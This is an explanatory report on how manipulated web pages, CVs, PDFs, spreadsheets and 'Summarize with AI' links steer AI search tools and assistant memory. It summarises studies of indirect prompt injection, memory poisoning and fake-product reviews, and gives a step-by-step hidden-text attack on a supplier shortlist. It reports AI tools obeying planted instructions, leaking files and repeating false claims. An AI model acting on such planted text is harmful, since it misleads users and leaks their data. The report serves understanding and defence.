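# Business content poisoning: how manipulated web pages and company documents steer AI answers

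## How text written by outsiders enters an AI tool's answer

Content poisoning is the practice of publishing or editing text so that an AI tool that reads it gives the answer the writer wants. An AI tool here means any product built on a language model that answers, summarises or recommends from text it receives or fetches. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, the AI summary at the top of a Google results page, and an office assistant that answers staff questions from the company's shared drive. In business, people who do this usually want a product recommended, a rival left off the list, a CV passed to interview or an invoice approved. They need no password or access to the model, as long as they can write somewhere the tool will read.

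Suppose a buyer at a small firm asks an AI tool to shortlist three invoicing suppliers. The tool searches the web, picks some pages and passes their text to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). People unknown to both the buyer and the tool's maker wrote nearly everything the model will read about the suppliers.

### From the question to the shortlist

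The tool searches the web only for some requests. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge and searches when the answer depends on current prices or on particular organisations and products. A request for a supplier shortlist is the kind that leads to a search.

Next the tool writes its search queries, which may differ considerably from what the buyer typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send narrower ones after reviewing the results. Google's guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates a set of related queries at once. For the invoicing question, these might cover prices, reviews and the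 needs of small firms. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while some comparisons take ten or more. Each search returns another list of results in which an outsider's page can appear, so comparing suppliers exposes the tool to more outside text than looking up a phone number.

Saved notes about the user can also affect the search. Some tools keep these notes in an assistant memory and apply them in later conversations. According to OpenAI's page, ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a query. A note that the buyer favours a certain supplier could therefore bias the search before the tool opens any pages.

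Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, a study of fake products in AI shopping advice, write the rest of the process in two lines. A search engine S takes the question q and the web W and returns the top K pages:

E = S(q; W) = {w₁, …, w_K}

The tool then joins those pages to the question, x = [E; q], and the model generates its answer from x. Someone who plants fake pages changes only W, so the search engine, the tool and the model all still work as designed.

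The joined text x is the core of the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes. The basic version of Anthropic's search tool puts every result into the context. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run a short program to filter the results, so a retrieved page may not reach the context whole.

### How retrieval picks its passages

To choose the top K passages, the system scores each one against the question. A common method uses an embedding model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers (vectors), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system then measures the angle between the question's vector and each passage's vector, usually with cosine similarity. This is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the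 vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses invented vectors with two entries each to show the arithmetic. The buyer's question has the vector (0.60, 0.80). All the vectors below have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing, and the value in the top row is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96.

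| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's page on plans for small firms | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Forum thread comparing invoicing tools | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| Trade magazine's test of supplier B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Tax guidance on what an invoice must show | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| Office lunch menu | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.00 |

Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring passages and discards the rest. With k = 3, the model receives the supplier's page, the forum thread and the magazine test. Now somebody publishes a post that closely follows the wording buyers tend to use and recommends a little-known supplier, Firm X. Its vector is about (0.69, 0.72), which scores 0.99. The post ranks first, and the magazine test, the only passage that an editor reviewed, drops to fourth, so the model doesn't receive it.

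The score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true or who wrote it. The writer also doesn't need to guess the buyer's exact words, because embeddings group text by meaning. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a small public embedding model to sort differently worded texts by purpose, and counted two texts as neighbours if their cosine distance was at most 0.4 (a similarity of at least 0.6).

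Web search uses other signals besides similarity. OpenAI says it uses multiple ranking factors meant to favour relevant and reliable information, and Google's AI features rely on its ordinary ranking and spam systems. A well-worded post on an unknown site may therefore not be selected from the open web, but a small company system may have little besides similarity to rank documents by.

### One stream of text

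When the model starts writing, its context holds the developer's instructions, the buyer's question and the text of the chosen pages. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers by repeatedly predicting the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with a database. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command, but a language model has no such separation inside it.

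His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The developer intends the scoring rule as an instruction and the CV as data, but if an applicant hides an order to approve the CV in its text, the model may follow it. Developers can label fetched text as data and train models to give developers' instructions priority. Both measures make this less likely, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore the hidden order. Khodayari and colleagues likewise find no reliable mechanism in these applications for separating instructions from outside data. In the invoicing case, a line addressed to AI assistants on a supplier's website reaches the model in the same form as the buyer's request.

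### What a person sees and what the model receives

The buyer might check the cited pages and still not see the text the model received. A browser uses a page's code to display its contents with the specified colours, sizes and positions. An AI tool commonly runs the code through a text extractor instead, which discards the layout and keeps the words. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for instance, retrieves the full text of a page and automatically extracts the text of PDFs.

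Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put six instructions to AI assistants on a fake council page about bin collections. Four reached the model as ordinary page text: one in a block that the page's styling told browsers not to display, one in white letters on a white background, one in an element a single pixel in size, and one in a visible note. The extractor ignored the styling, so it kept the text that the styling hid from human readers. It dropped the other two instructions, which were in a comment in the page's code and in an image description. The four that got through had no effect on any of the three routes he tested; the assistants gave the correct prices and reported the instructions as untrusted text. Saxton tested only one page and one home-built system, and he does not assume that another page would give the same result.

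Other ways to hide text include making it fully transparent or placing it underneath an image, according to *PhantomLint* (2025), a work on detecting hidden text. Hidden comments can also reach an AI tool. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that visitors to the code-sharing site GitHub never see these comments, but an AI agent that reads the raw text does. Of 142.7 million discussion items there, 3.4% contained some kind of hidden text, though not necessarily instructions or anything hostile.

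The text that reaches the model depends heavily on the extractor. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared several on the same programming tutorials and found that one removed code samples that another kept. People can also see content that the model misses. OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, the manual for an AI agent's page-reading tool, warns that the tool does not run JavaScript, so it can miss anything a script adds after the page loads in a browser.

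A business document can show a person one thing and give an AI model another. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet whose total is stored as 1,000,000. A routine number format displays the figure in thousands, so a manager sees $1,000 and may approve it, but widely used extractors ignore the format and give the model the full million. Across ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Li found 19 kinds of content that people cannot see but at least one extractor reads, and 12 that people can see but at least one extractor drops. The number format alone misled all four chat assistants tested, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine trials out of ten.

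PDFs can similarly show a person one text and give an AI tool another. The file stores the shapes drawn on the page separately from the record of which letters they represent, which is meant to support search and accessibility. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built 25 kinds of PDF in which the two disagree and tested them on seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12. A supplier's quote could therefore show the buyer one monthly fee while the tool that compares quotes reads a lower one.

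A tool could avoid much of this by looking at an image of each page, as a person does. Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text. Liu and Ming also found a chat service that seemed safe with short PDFs but was vulnerable with longer ones, possibly because it switches to text extraction for longer files.

### Who can write what the tool reads

| Writer | Where the AI tool meets the text | Who checks it first |
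|---|---|---|
| A site's owner | The firm's own web pages, including parts no visitor sees | Nobody outside the firm |
| A reviewer or forum member | Review sites, forums, blog platforms, comments | Often nobody |
| A seller | Marketplace listings and shop catalogues | The marketplace, which also fixes the format |
| A job applicant | A CV that goes to a screening tool | A recruiter, if one opens the file |
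| A supplier | Quotes, contracts and invoices sent as PDF or Office files | Whoever opens the file, who sees only the displayed page |
| An employee with edit rights | Documents in the knowledge base, the store from which an internal AI tool retrieves passages | Colleagues, if anybody reviews edits |

User-generated content, meaning pages where any account holder can post, is the easiest place for an outsider to start. These pages rank in search on the reputation of the site that hosts them, and they were the top search result for over half of Luo and Chen's shopping questions.

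Site operators nevertheless plant most of the instructions that researchers have counted. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases aimed at AI systems and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, people who supply content such as job adverts to a platform 17.6%, and ordinary commenters 1.8%. The search could find only text that gives a model an order in familiar wording, so the low figure for commenters does not show how many fake reviews there are.

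### Planted instructions and planted claims

Firm X can try to influence AI answers in two ways. It can add a line to its website instructing any AI tool to rank Firm X first. The security literature calls this kind of planted instruction indirect prompt injection. Or it can publish a review that credits Firm X with an award it never won. This planted claim reads as ordinary content and contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will not flag it. Luo and Chen require the fake pages in their study to contain no instructions and to pass for normal user posts.

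Whether text is hidden doesn't depend on whether it contains an instruction. Saxton's page included an instruction in plain view, while Li's spreadsheet contains no instruction but misleads a model through a figure that no person sees. The two kinds can also overlap, because an instruction can be about what to believe. Khodayari and colleagues found one site with 540 pages containing instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its subject and distrust every other source.

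Text planted on web pages can also corrupt a model's training data, which is a different subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated planting reader comments on web pages and found that about 72% survived the text extraction that precedes training. Text that gets into the training data can change the model itself, and so affect answers even when a tool never fetches the page. The planted instructions and claims described in this report don't change the model, and affect an answer only when a tool places them in the model's context.

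### Three views of the problem

Security specialists such as David C think the design is flawed because the model acts on text it should only read, and no patch is likely to remove the weakness entirely. Luo and Chen see the problem in how models judge evidence, since a tool that ignores every planted instruction can still recommend a product that does not exist. Search companies and marketers see a continuation of the old contest over rankings. Many marketers call their work generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means editing or publishing content, honestly or deceptively, so that AI tools mention it more. Google tells site owners that its existing ranking and spam systems also apply to its AI answers, and that inauthentic mentions help less than people think.

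Firms spend differently depending on which view they hold. A firm that fears planted instructions will restrict what its tools can do, one that fears planted claims will check sources, and one that sees the content as marketing will watch its rankings and publish more. Which firm is right depends on whether instructions or false claims change a recommendation more, how often either works on the tools people use, and whether a company's own files are safer than the web. It also depends on how much each defence costs, how many answers are lost because of it, and who bears the loss when the buyer signs with Firm X.

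## The view that it is a security flaw: AI tools obey text they should only read

Before 2023, people who studied harmful prompts (a prompt is the text someone gives a language model) mostly focused on prompts written by users. A user might talk a chatbot out of its rules, but the damage stayed in that user's own conversation. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which an outsider puts instructions in a page, email or document that an AI tool later fetches for a user the outsider has never met.

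Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, the assistant Microsoft had just built into its search engine using OpenAI's GPT-4. In a sidebar of Microsoft's browser, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions into the hidden comments of pages on their own computers, then chatted as an ordinary user would. One set of instructions made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, and another made it deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. A third told it to give no answers from The New York Times. Bing Chat then searched for evidence to justify excluding the newspaper, and in one session it cited an article about the paper losing its Twitter badge as proof that the paper had lost its credibility. The researchers also got Bing Chat to present advertisements as normal answers.

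These were demonstrations, with no attack success rate, and the researchers planted nothing on the public web. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Bing Chat at the time ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but similar prompts got through when they were inside a web page. The system they tested is long out of date, but security specialists still use their argument.

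A language model receives data and instructions in the same context and can act on any text there, so Greshake and colleagues compared having it read an untrusted page to running an untrusted program. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises firms that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using one for the job.

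### Why labels don't settle who is speaking

Developers can wrap each part of a model's context in markers that give its role, such as the user's request, the model's own reasoning or text from a web search. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these markers.

The researchers took ordinary passages of web text, wrapped each one in the markers of five roles, and recorded the activity inside the model as it read them. Because the words were the same each time, a classifier trained on these recordings could learn only the effect of the markers. They then used the classifier on a conversation about gardening, run through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no markers, the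 average was 83%. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, it was 85% again, and the same passages scored only 2% as user text. The model's internal sense of who was speaking depended on how the text sounded and very little on the markers.

This seems to help planted instructions work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent (a tool that also takes actions) to leak data, and grouped them by how strongly the model confused the roles. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. The researchers did not test product recommendations, but their result suggests why an AI tool might obey a line on a supplier's website as if the buyer had written it, if the line sounds like the buyer. They also argue that a model can learn to refuse familiar attacks without learning where text comes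 from, in which case attacks with unfamiliar wording can still succeed.

### One attack on the supplier shortlist

In the invoicing example, an attack by Firm X could go like this:

1. Firm X publishes a guide to invoicing tools for small firms. Most of it is accurate. In white letters on the white background, it adds a note in the style of a user's request, asking for Firm X at the top of any shortlist and for supplier B to be left out.
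2. The buyer asks an AI tool for three suppliers. The guide closely matches the question, so the search returns it along with a forum thread and a magazine's favourable test of supplier B.
3. The text extractor discards the colours and keeps the words, so the note enters the context with the rest of the guide.
4. The model now has the buyer's request and Firm X's request in one stream of text. If it takes the note for part of the buyer's request, it follows both.
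5. It may search again, this time for praise of Firm X or complaints about supplier B, much as Bing Chat looked for evidence against The New York Times.
6. The answer puts Firm X first, gives reasons and links to the guide. The buyer opens the link and finds a sensible article with no visible note.

The magazine's test was in the model's context throughout, so better search results would not have helped supplier B. The attack can still fail if the search does not return the guide, the extractor drops the note, or the model recognises the note and warns the buyer, as the assistants did in Saxton's test.

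Security staff worry about this flaw partly because it can do more harm than skewing a shortlist. UT Austin's lecture slides on AI agents cite EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot send out files. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ranks planted instructions by what the attacker wants. It rates getting a weak candidate past an AI recruitment screen as medium severity, promoting a phishing site through AI recommendations as high, and destroying data as critical. A legitimate firm that wants to top a shortlist doesn't fit this scale well, because the medium level covers bias in "non-financial contexts" and the high level mostly covers scams and theft.

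Unit 42 found one page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text telling AI advertisement checkers that a compliance team had already validated the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked on a checker in real use. Even so, its article opens with its own instruction to AI agents, telling them not to follow the commands quoted further down.

### Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" links

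In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant instructions in the memories of people's AI assistants. The researchers called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

It relies on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now offer. Each button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, and the link's address can contain a prompt. When a visitor clicks, the prompt appears in the assistant's input box as though the visitor had typed it. A legitimate prompt asks only for a summary of the page, but the ones Microsoft collected also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for a subject in future conversations. Visitors can see the prompt by hovering over the button and reading the full address, but the button's label doesn't mention it.

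Microsoft tried this with an invented productivity website, and The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots. After one click, the assistant's memory recorded the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice, although that instruction came from the website.

The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind ("over 50" in Microsoft's opening summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor. Several prompts contained only an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive contained whole passages of sales copy, including product features, for the assistant to save.

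Some secondary reports get these numbers wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the number of companies as over 50, which was the number of prompts.

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers had promoted openly. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) introduced a method called CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", in June 2025, about eight months before Microsoft's study. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* compares the buttons to those for sharing pages on social media. A website owner can install ready-made code or generate the links with *AI Share Button URL Creator*, a web page advertised as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory".

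Search trade publications disagreed about the buttons. Search Engine Land describes them as shortcuts for summarising a page or saving it in an assistant's memory. Before Microsoft's study appeared, Search Engine Journal had objected that nothing in the link warns people about the memory request. Microsoft similarly objects, comparing the practice to adware, which gets onto a device without clear consent and keeps promoting products there.

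The study counts attempts but gives no success rate. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The sample came from links in emails, so it can't show how many websites carry such buttons. The most alarming stories in the study are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier weeks after clicking a button. In another, a freelancer asks which invoicing tools other freelancers recommend and keeps getting the same name. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise them.

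These links don't quite fit the original argument about data and instructions, because the company's words arrive in the user's own input box. An assistant that perfectly separated users from web pages would still treat those words as the user's request. Greshake and colleagues listed this method separately in 2023 as "user-driven" injection, in which an attacker tricks users into entering the prompt themselves. Better labels on fetched pages would do little to prevent it, so the assistant would need to check with the user before saving the note.

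### How one click becomes a lasting bias

A planted instruction on a web page normally affects only conversations in which the tool reads that page. Assistant memory removes this limit. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two formulas. In the first conversation, the assistant receives some input U, which can include a document, and adds notes to its memory M:

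M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

W is the part of the system that decides what to save, and M′ is the memory afterwards. In a later conversation, the user asks a new question, U′. A retrieval step R picks out saved notes, and the model G writes the answer y from the question and those notes:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The second formula doesn't include the original page, so the note would still be there even if the company took its button down the next day.

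For the bias to reach an answer, the assistant has to save the note, retrieve it later and let it affect what it writes. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these stages on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents, then planted text in documents such as news articles and legal filings. The table gives the range across the six models for planted notes about preferences, beliefs and similar matters.

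| Stage | Later question on a related subject | Later question on an unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the note | 64.2–99.8% | Same, since saving comes before the question |
| System retrieves it | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Retrieved note affects the answer | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| All three, end to end | 41.0–73.9% | 0–1.0% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates for related questions (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) gives about a 50% chance that a planted document changes a later answer on the same subject. This is only a rough estimate because the researchers measured the stages separately. A note that the buyer prefers Firm X would come up when the buyer asks about invoicing, which is the only time Firm X needs it, and would hardly ever affect a question about holidays.

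The rates of saving in the table apply where the model itself selects what to remember. Where a separate program manages the memory, they ranged from 13.6% to 86.4%. These figures don't measure how often the links Microsoft found succeed, because those links deliver the prompt differently. Wording also matters a great deal. With a simpler method from earlier work, which places the text in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved the note in 4.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The companies Microsoft identified used plain wording too, but their requests arrived as if from the user, which may make an assistant more likely to save them.

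A fuller memory weakens the effect of planted notes. *Hidden in Memory* mixed them with harmless ones, and *MemoryDojo* (2026), which tests several memory systems, first loaded a long history of ordinary conversations. The planted notes still worked, but less well, because more notes competed for retrieval. A buyer who has used an assistant for years may therefore be somewhat less exposed than one who has just started.

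ChatGPT may also use saved notes when it writes search queries, so a saved preference for Firm X could bring in more pages about Firm X and make the answer appear well supported. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a whole website may also trust the comments and forum posts there, which the company that runs the site didn't write and may never have checked.

### Microsoft's advice

Microsoft tells users to check where an AI link leads before clicking and to treat it as carefully as a program they are about to download. It also advises them to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a doubtful link. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, these memories are in the personalisation settings. Reviewing them is probably the most useful of these steps, since it can reveal a planted note however it got there. Microsoft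 also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This is a weaker check, because the same model writes the explanation, possibly with the planted note still in its context.

Microsoft provides queries that security teams can use to search emails, Teams messages and records of clicks for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A match in an email shows only that the link arrived, and a recorded click doesn't show that the assistant saved anything, so somebody still has to check the user's memory. The queries can also miss a company that words its request differently. David C warns that any filter for known bad phrases has this weakness, since there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. The queries reach back 30 days at most, so they might miss a case like Microsoft's own scenario, in which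 the finance chief had clicked the button "weeks earlier".

### A tool that obeys no planted instruction can still repeat a lie

Critics argue that people who hold the security view mistake one way of getting a false answer for the whole problem. Even if developers stopped AI tools from following any instructions on web pages, Firm X could delete its hidden note and rely on a review with an invented award instead. The model would read the review as data, as the security view requires, and might still put Firm X first.

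Security researchers can reply that an instruction gives an attacker more control. A false review adds one opinion to those in the context, while an instruction can direct the model to ignore the others, as Bing Chat ignored The New York Times. This is a fair point about what each kind of text could do, but it doesn't show which changes more recommendations in practice.

OpenAI concedes more in its reply, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that models have become less vulnerable to blunt orders, and that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other. Their example is a 2025 email that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. It lists routine tasks and tells the AI assistant that it is already authorized to look up and submit an employee's details. In tests with one particular user request,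 the email worked half the time. Such an email contains little that a filter could catch, and Shadwell and Spânu say that detecting it becomes the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie.

They therefore recommend assuming that somebody will sometimes mislead the tool, and limiting what it can do when that happens. Companies limit their support staff in the same way, by letting them give refunds only up to a set amount. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

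OpenAI has also compared prompt injection to online scams, another problem nobody has fully solved. The Decoder calls that comparison misleading, and the work of Ye and colleagues offers one reason to agree. An employee who falls for a scam email usually knows that it came from outside the company, whereas a model may mistake an outsider's text for the user's.

Limiting a tool's actions makes sense when the danger is a payment or a leaked file. It helps much less with a shortlist, because the harmful output is the answer itself and the buyer acts on it. A spending limit could stop the buyer's AI tool from paying Firm X, but the buyer could still believe the invented award. Greshake and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2023 when they considered having a second model watch the first. They thought it might catch some scams but doubted that it would catch disinformation, since it would have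 to check the answer against fetched sources, which could mislead it too.

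## The view that it is an evidence problem: AI tools believe false text

A filter for planted instructions would miss Firm X's review with the invented award, and the AI tool's answer would show few signs of the problem. Luo and Chen point out that a hijacked tool often produces odd text or strays from its task, whereas a shortlist that includes a fake supplier still looks like a normal answer. Reading the review more closely doesn't help, because its wording would be the same if the award were real, so somebody has to look up the award.

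*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that safety training mostly teaches models to recognise and refuse orders, whereas a planted claim changes the evidence. The claim makes a source look authoritative, or makes several sources seem to agree, and the model then reaches the intended recommendation by itself. If this is right, the deeper fault is that models give false text too much weight.

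Their own experiments qualify the idea that the answer looks normal. They planted false pages in search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then asked a second model to rate each answer's credibility from 0 to 1 without telling it about the attack. Answers that endorsed the planted product averaged 0.39, and the rest averaged 0.79. The models that had written the answers gave higher ratings. On consumer technology, they gave their own corrupted answers an average of 0.61, while the outside model gave them 0.30. A separate model may therefore detect that something is wrong, but asking the tool to grade its own answer is a weak test.

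### How FORGE works

Luo and Chen built their test, FORGE, after a Chinese television exposé of firms that seed fake reviews for money. They chose 225 real products, 15 in each of 15 categories, counting restaurants and hotels as products. For each one, they entered a question in Chinese, such as which five phones are most worth buying, into a live search service and saved the first ten usable pages.

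Next, software proposed the brand that each page featured most, a person confirmed or corrected the choice, and the researchers replaced that brand throughout with an invented one, such as "Lange phone". The page's address, place in the results and praise for the product stayed the same. In the main test, they altered the top three pages, then gave 12 models all ten pages and asked for recommendations. Since only the name had changed, any invented brand in an answer came from the swap.

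One model paired with one product makes a cell. Luo and Chen count a cell as fooled if the invented brand appears in the answer the user would see, and they ignore the model's reasoning before it. If F is the set of fooled cells, M the set of models and P the set of products, then:

fooled rate = |F| / (|M| × |P|)

With 12 models and 225 products there were 2,700 cells. The fake brand appeared in 1,154 of them, an overall rate of 42.7%.

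Searching the answers for a fake brand's name could count a warning as a recommendation, so the researchers checked for this. In 99% of the fooled cells, the fake brand appeared in the numbered list of recommendations. Ten answers contained a warning phrase near the name. The researchers read eight of them, and none warned against the product. When they gave the models unaltered pages, none of the 275 answers contained a fake brand.

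FORGE alters pages after the search engine has returned them, so it measures what a model does with false pages but does not cover the work of getting them into the search results.

### How often the models recommended the fake

| Model | Fake in the answer | Fake ranked first | Fake in the answer, wholly invented reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% | 69% |
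| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% | 100% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 53% | 99% |

When models recommended the fake, they ranked it first in 57% of cases and in the top three in 84%.

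The last column comes from a smaller test on 75 of the products, in which the researchers replaced the whole text of the top three pages with glowing reviews written by a language model. This is closer to what Firm X would publish. The average fooled rate was 78%, against 38% for the name swap on the same products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model fooled less often by invented reviews than by swapped names. In a third version, the researchers left the pages intact and added one promotional paragraph to each, and the average fell to 25%. The drop may be because the real brands were still there to compete with the fake, but these pages also mentioned the fake less often.

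### First place, or several pages

A single false page usually has to come first to have much effect. Luo and Chen tested one altered page in each of the ten positions, with 45 digital products and the study's six open-weights models (models anyone can download). In first place, the page got the fake recommended in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. In lower positions, the six models averaged only 1% to 4%, although one reached 13% with the page in third place.

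Adding more altered pages had a large effect on the same models and products:

| Altered pages out of ten | Most resistant model | Average of six models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 78% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position, but this may not contradict the FORGE rank test. They moved three agreeing pages together rather than one page on its own, and they tested only Gemini 3 Flash, which that test did not include. Position may matter less once several pages agree.

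In FORGE's saved results, 52.4% of first-ranked pages were on sites with user-generated content, about twice the share in second or third place. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top three pages was on such a site. Luo and Chen classified the sites by hand and counted every unfamiliar one as commercial, so the true share in first place could be as high as 66.7%. Anyone can therefore write on the kind of site that usually ranks first, but the figures don't measure how often a new post would get there, and an established forum thread may be difficult to displace.

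### Why restaurants are worse than phones

The models recommended the fake most often in dining, in 81.7% of cases. Personal services and food supplements followed at about 60%. Phones and computers had the lowest rate, 22.8%.

Luo and Chen attribute this to how much a model's training data covers a market. The main phone makers appear many times in that data, so the model can compare an unknown name with familiar ones. The data contains much less about a barbecue restaurant in Shenzhen, the city they used for local questions.

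To test the explanation, they asked the six open-weights models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how much their lists agreed. For each pair of models, they divided the number of brands on both lists by the total number of different brands across the two. If two models each name five brands and share three, they name seven different brands in total, so they score 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with higher agreement tended to have lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

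The sample has only fifteen categories, and a second explanation also fits. The pages about home appliances featured 74 different brands, while those about dining featured 135. Among so many small brands, one more draws little attention, whatever the model knows. Luo and Chen found that the variety of brands in the pages was an even better predictor than the models' agreement. Under either explanation, the danger is greatest in markets without a few dominant brands, where buyers also most need advice. FORGE included no business software. Invoicing tools from famous makers might behave like phones, and local bookkeepers more like restaurants, but FORGE did not test this.

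The categories ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the test in English with 30 new products. The average rates were 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco, compared with 23%, 57% and 82% for the matching Chinese categories. Eight of the 12 models stayed within ten points of their Chinese average. One exception was Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in the main test, which recommended fake smartphones in 70% of English cases, up from 7% in Chinese. The 70% figure is rough because each English category had only ten products.

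### Bigger models and longer reasoning

Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Luo and Chen conclude that the larger model in a family is often more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B. Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families, where the cheaper models endorsed planted products more often. They warn that customers who choose cheaper models may get less safety without knowing it. A firm can't use these two studies to choose a safe model by size or price.

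Luo and Chen found that two models recommended the fake more often when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. These were the two models whose reasoning they could switch off, and they kept everything else the same. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake for 56.9% of products with reasoning on and 38.7% with it off, a difference of 18 points. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the rates were 80.4% and 71.6%, a difference of 9 points. For 53 products, Qwen recommended the fake only with reasoning on, and for 12 only with it off. If reasoning made no difference, those two numbers would be about equal.

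The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the main test, which used the same 225 products, these models had rates of 45.8% and 73.3%. The gaps shrink to about 7 and 2 points when measured from those rates.

Reasoning may do harm because the model builds on whatever it has just read. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models copied planted phrases such as "Many experts believe A is better" into their own chains of thought, sometimes nearly word for word. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that assume a false claim. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2–11% on average, but reasoning models still failed to challenge 37–70% of the false claims when the question assumed them most strongly. In many of the wrong answers, the model made small errors while collecting support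 for the claim, and later steps built on those errors.

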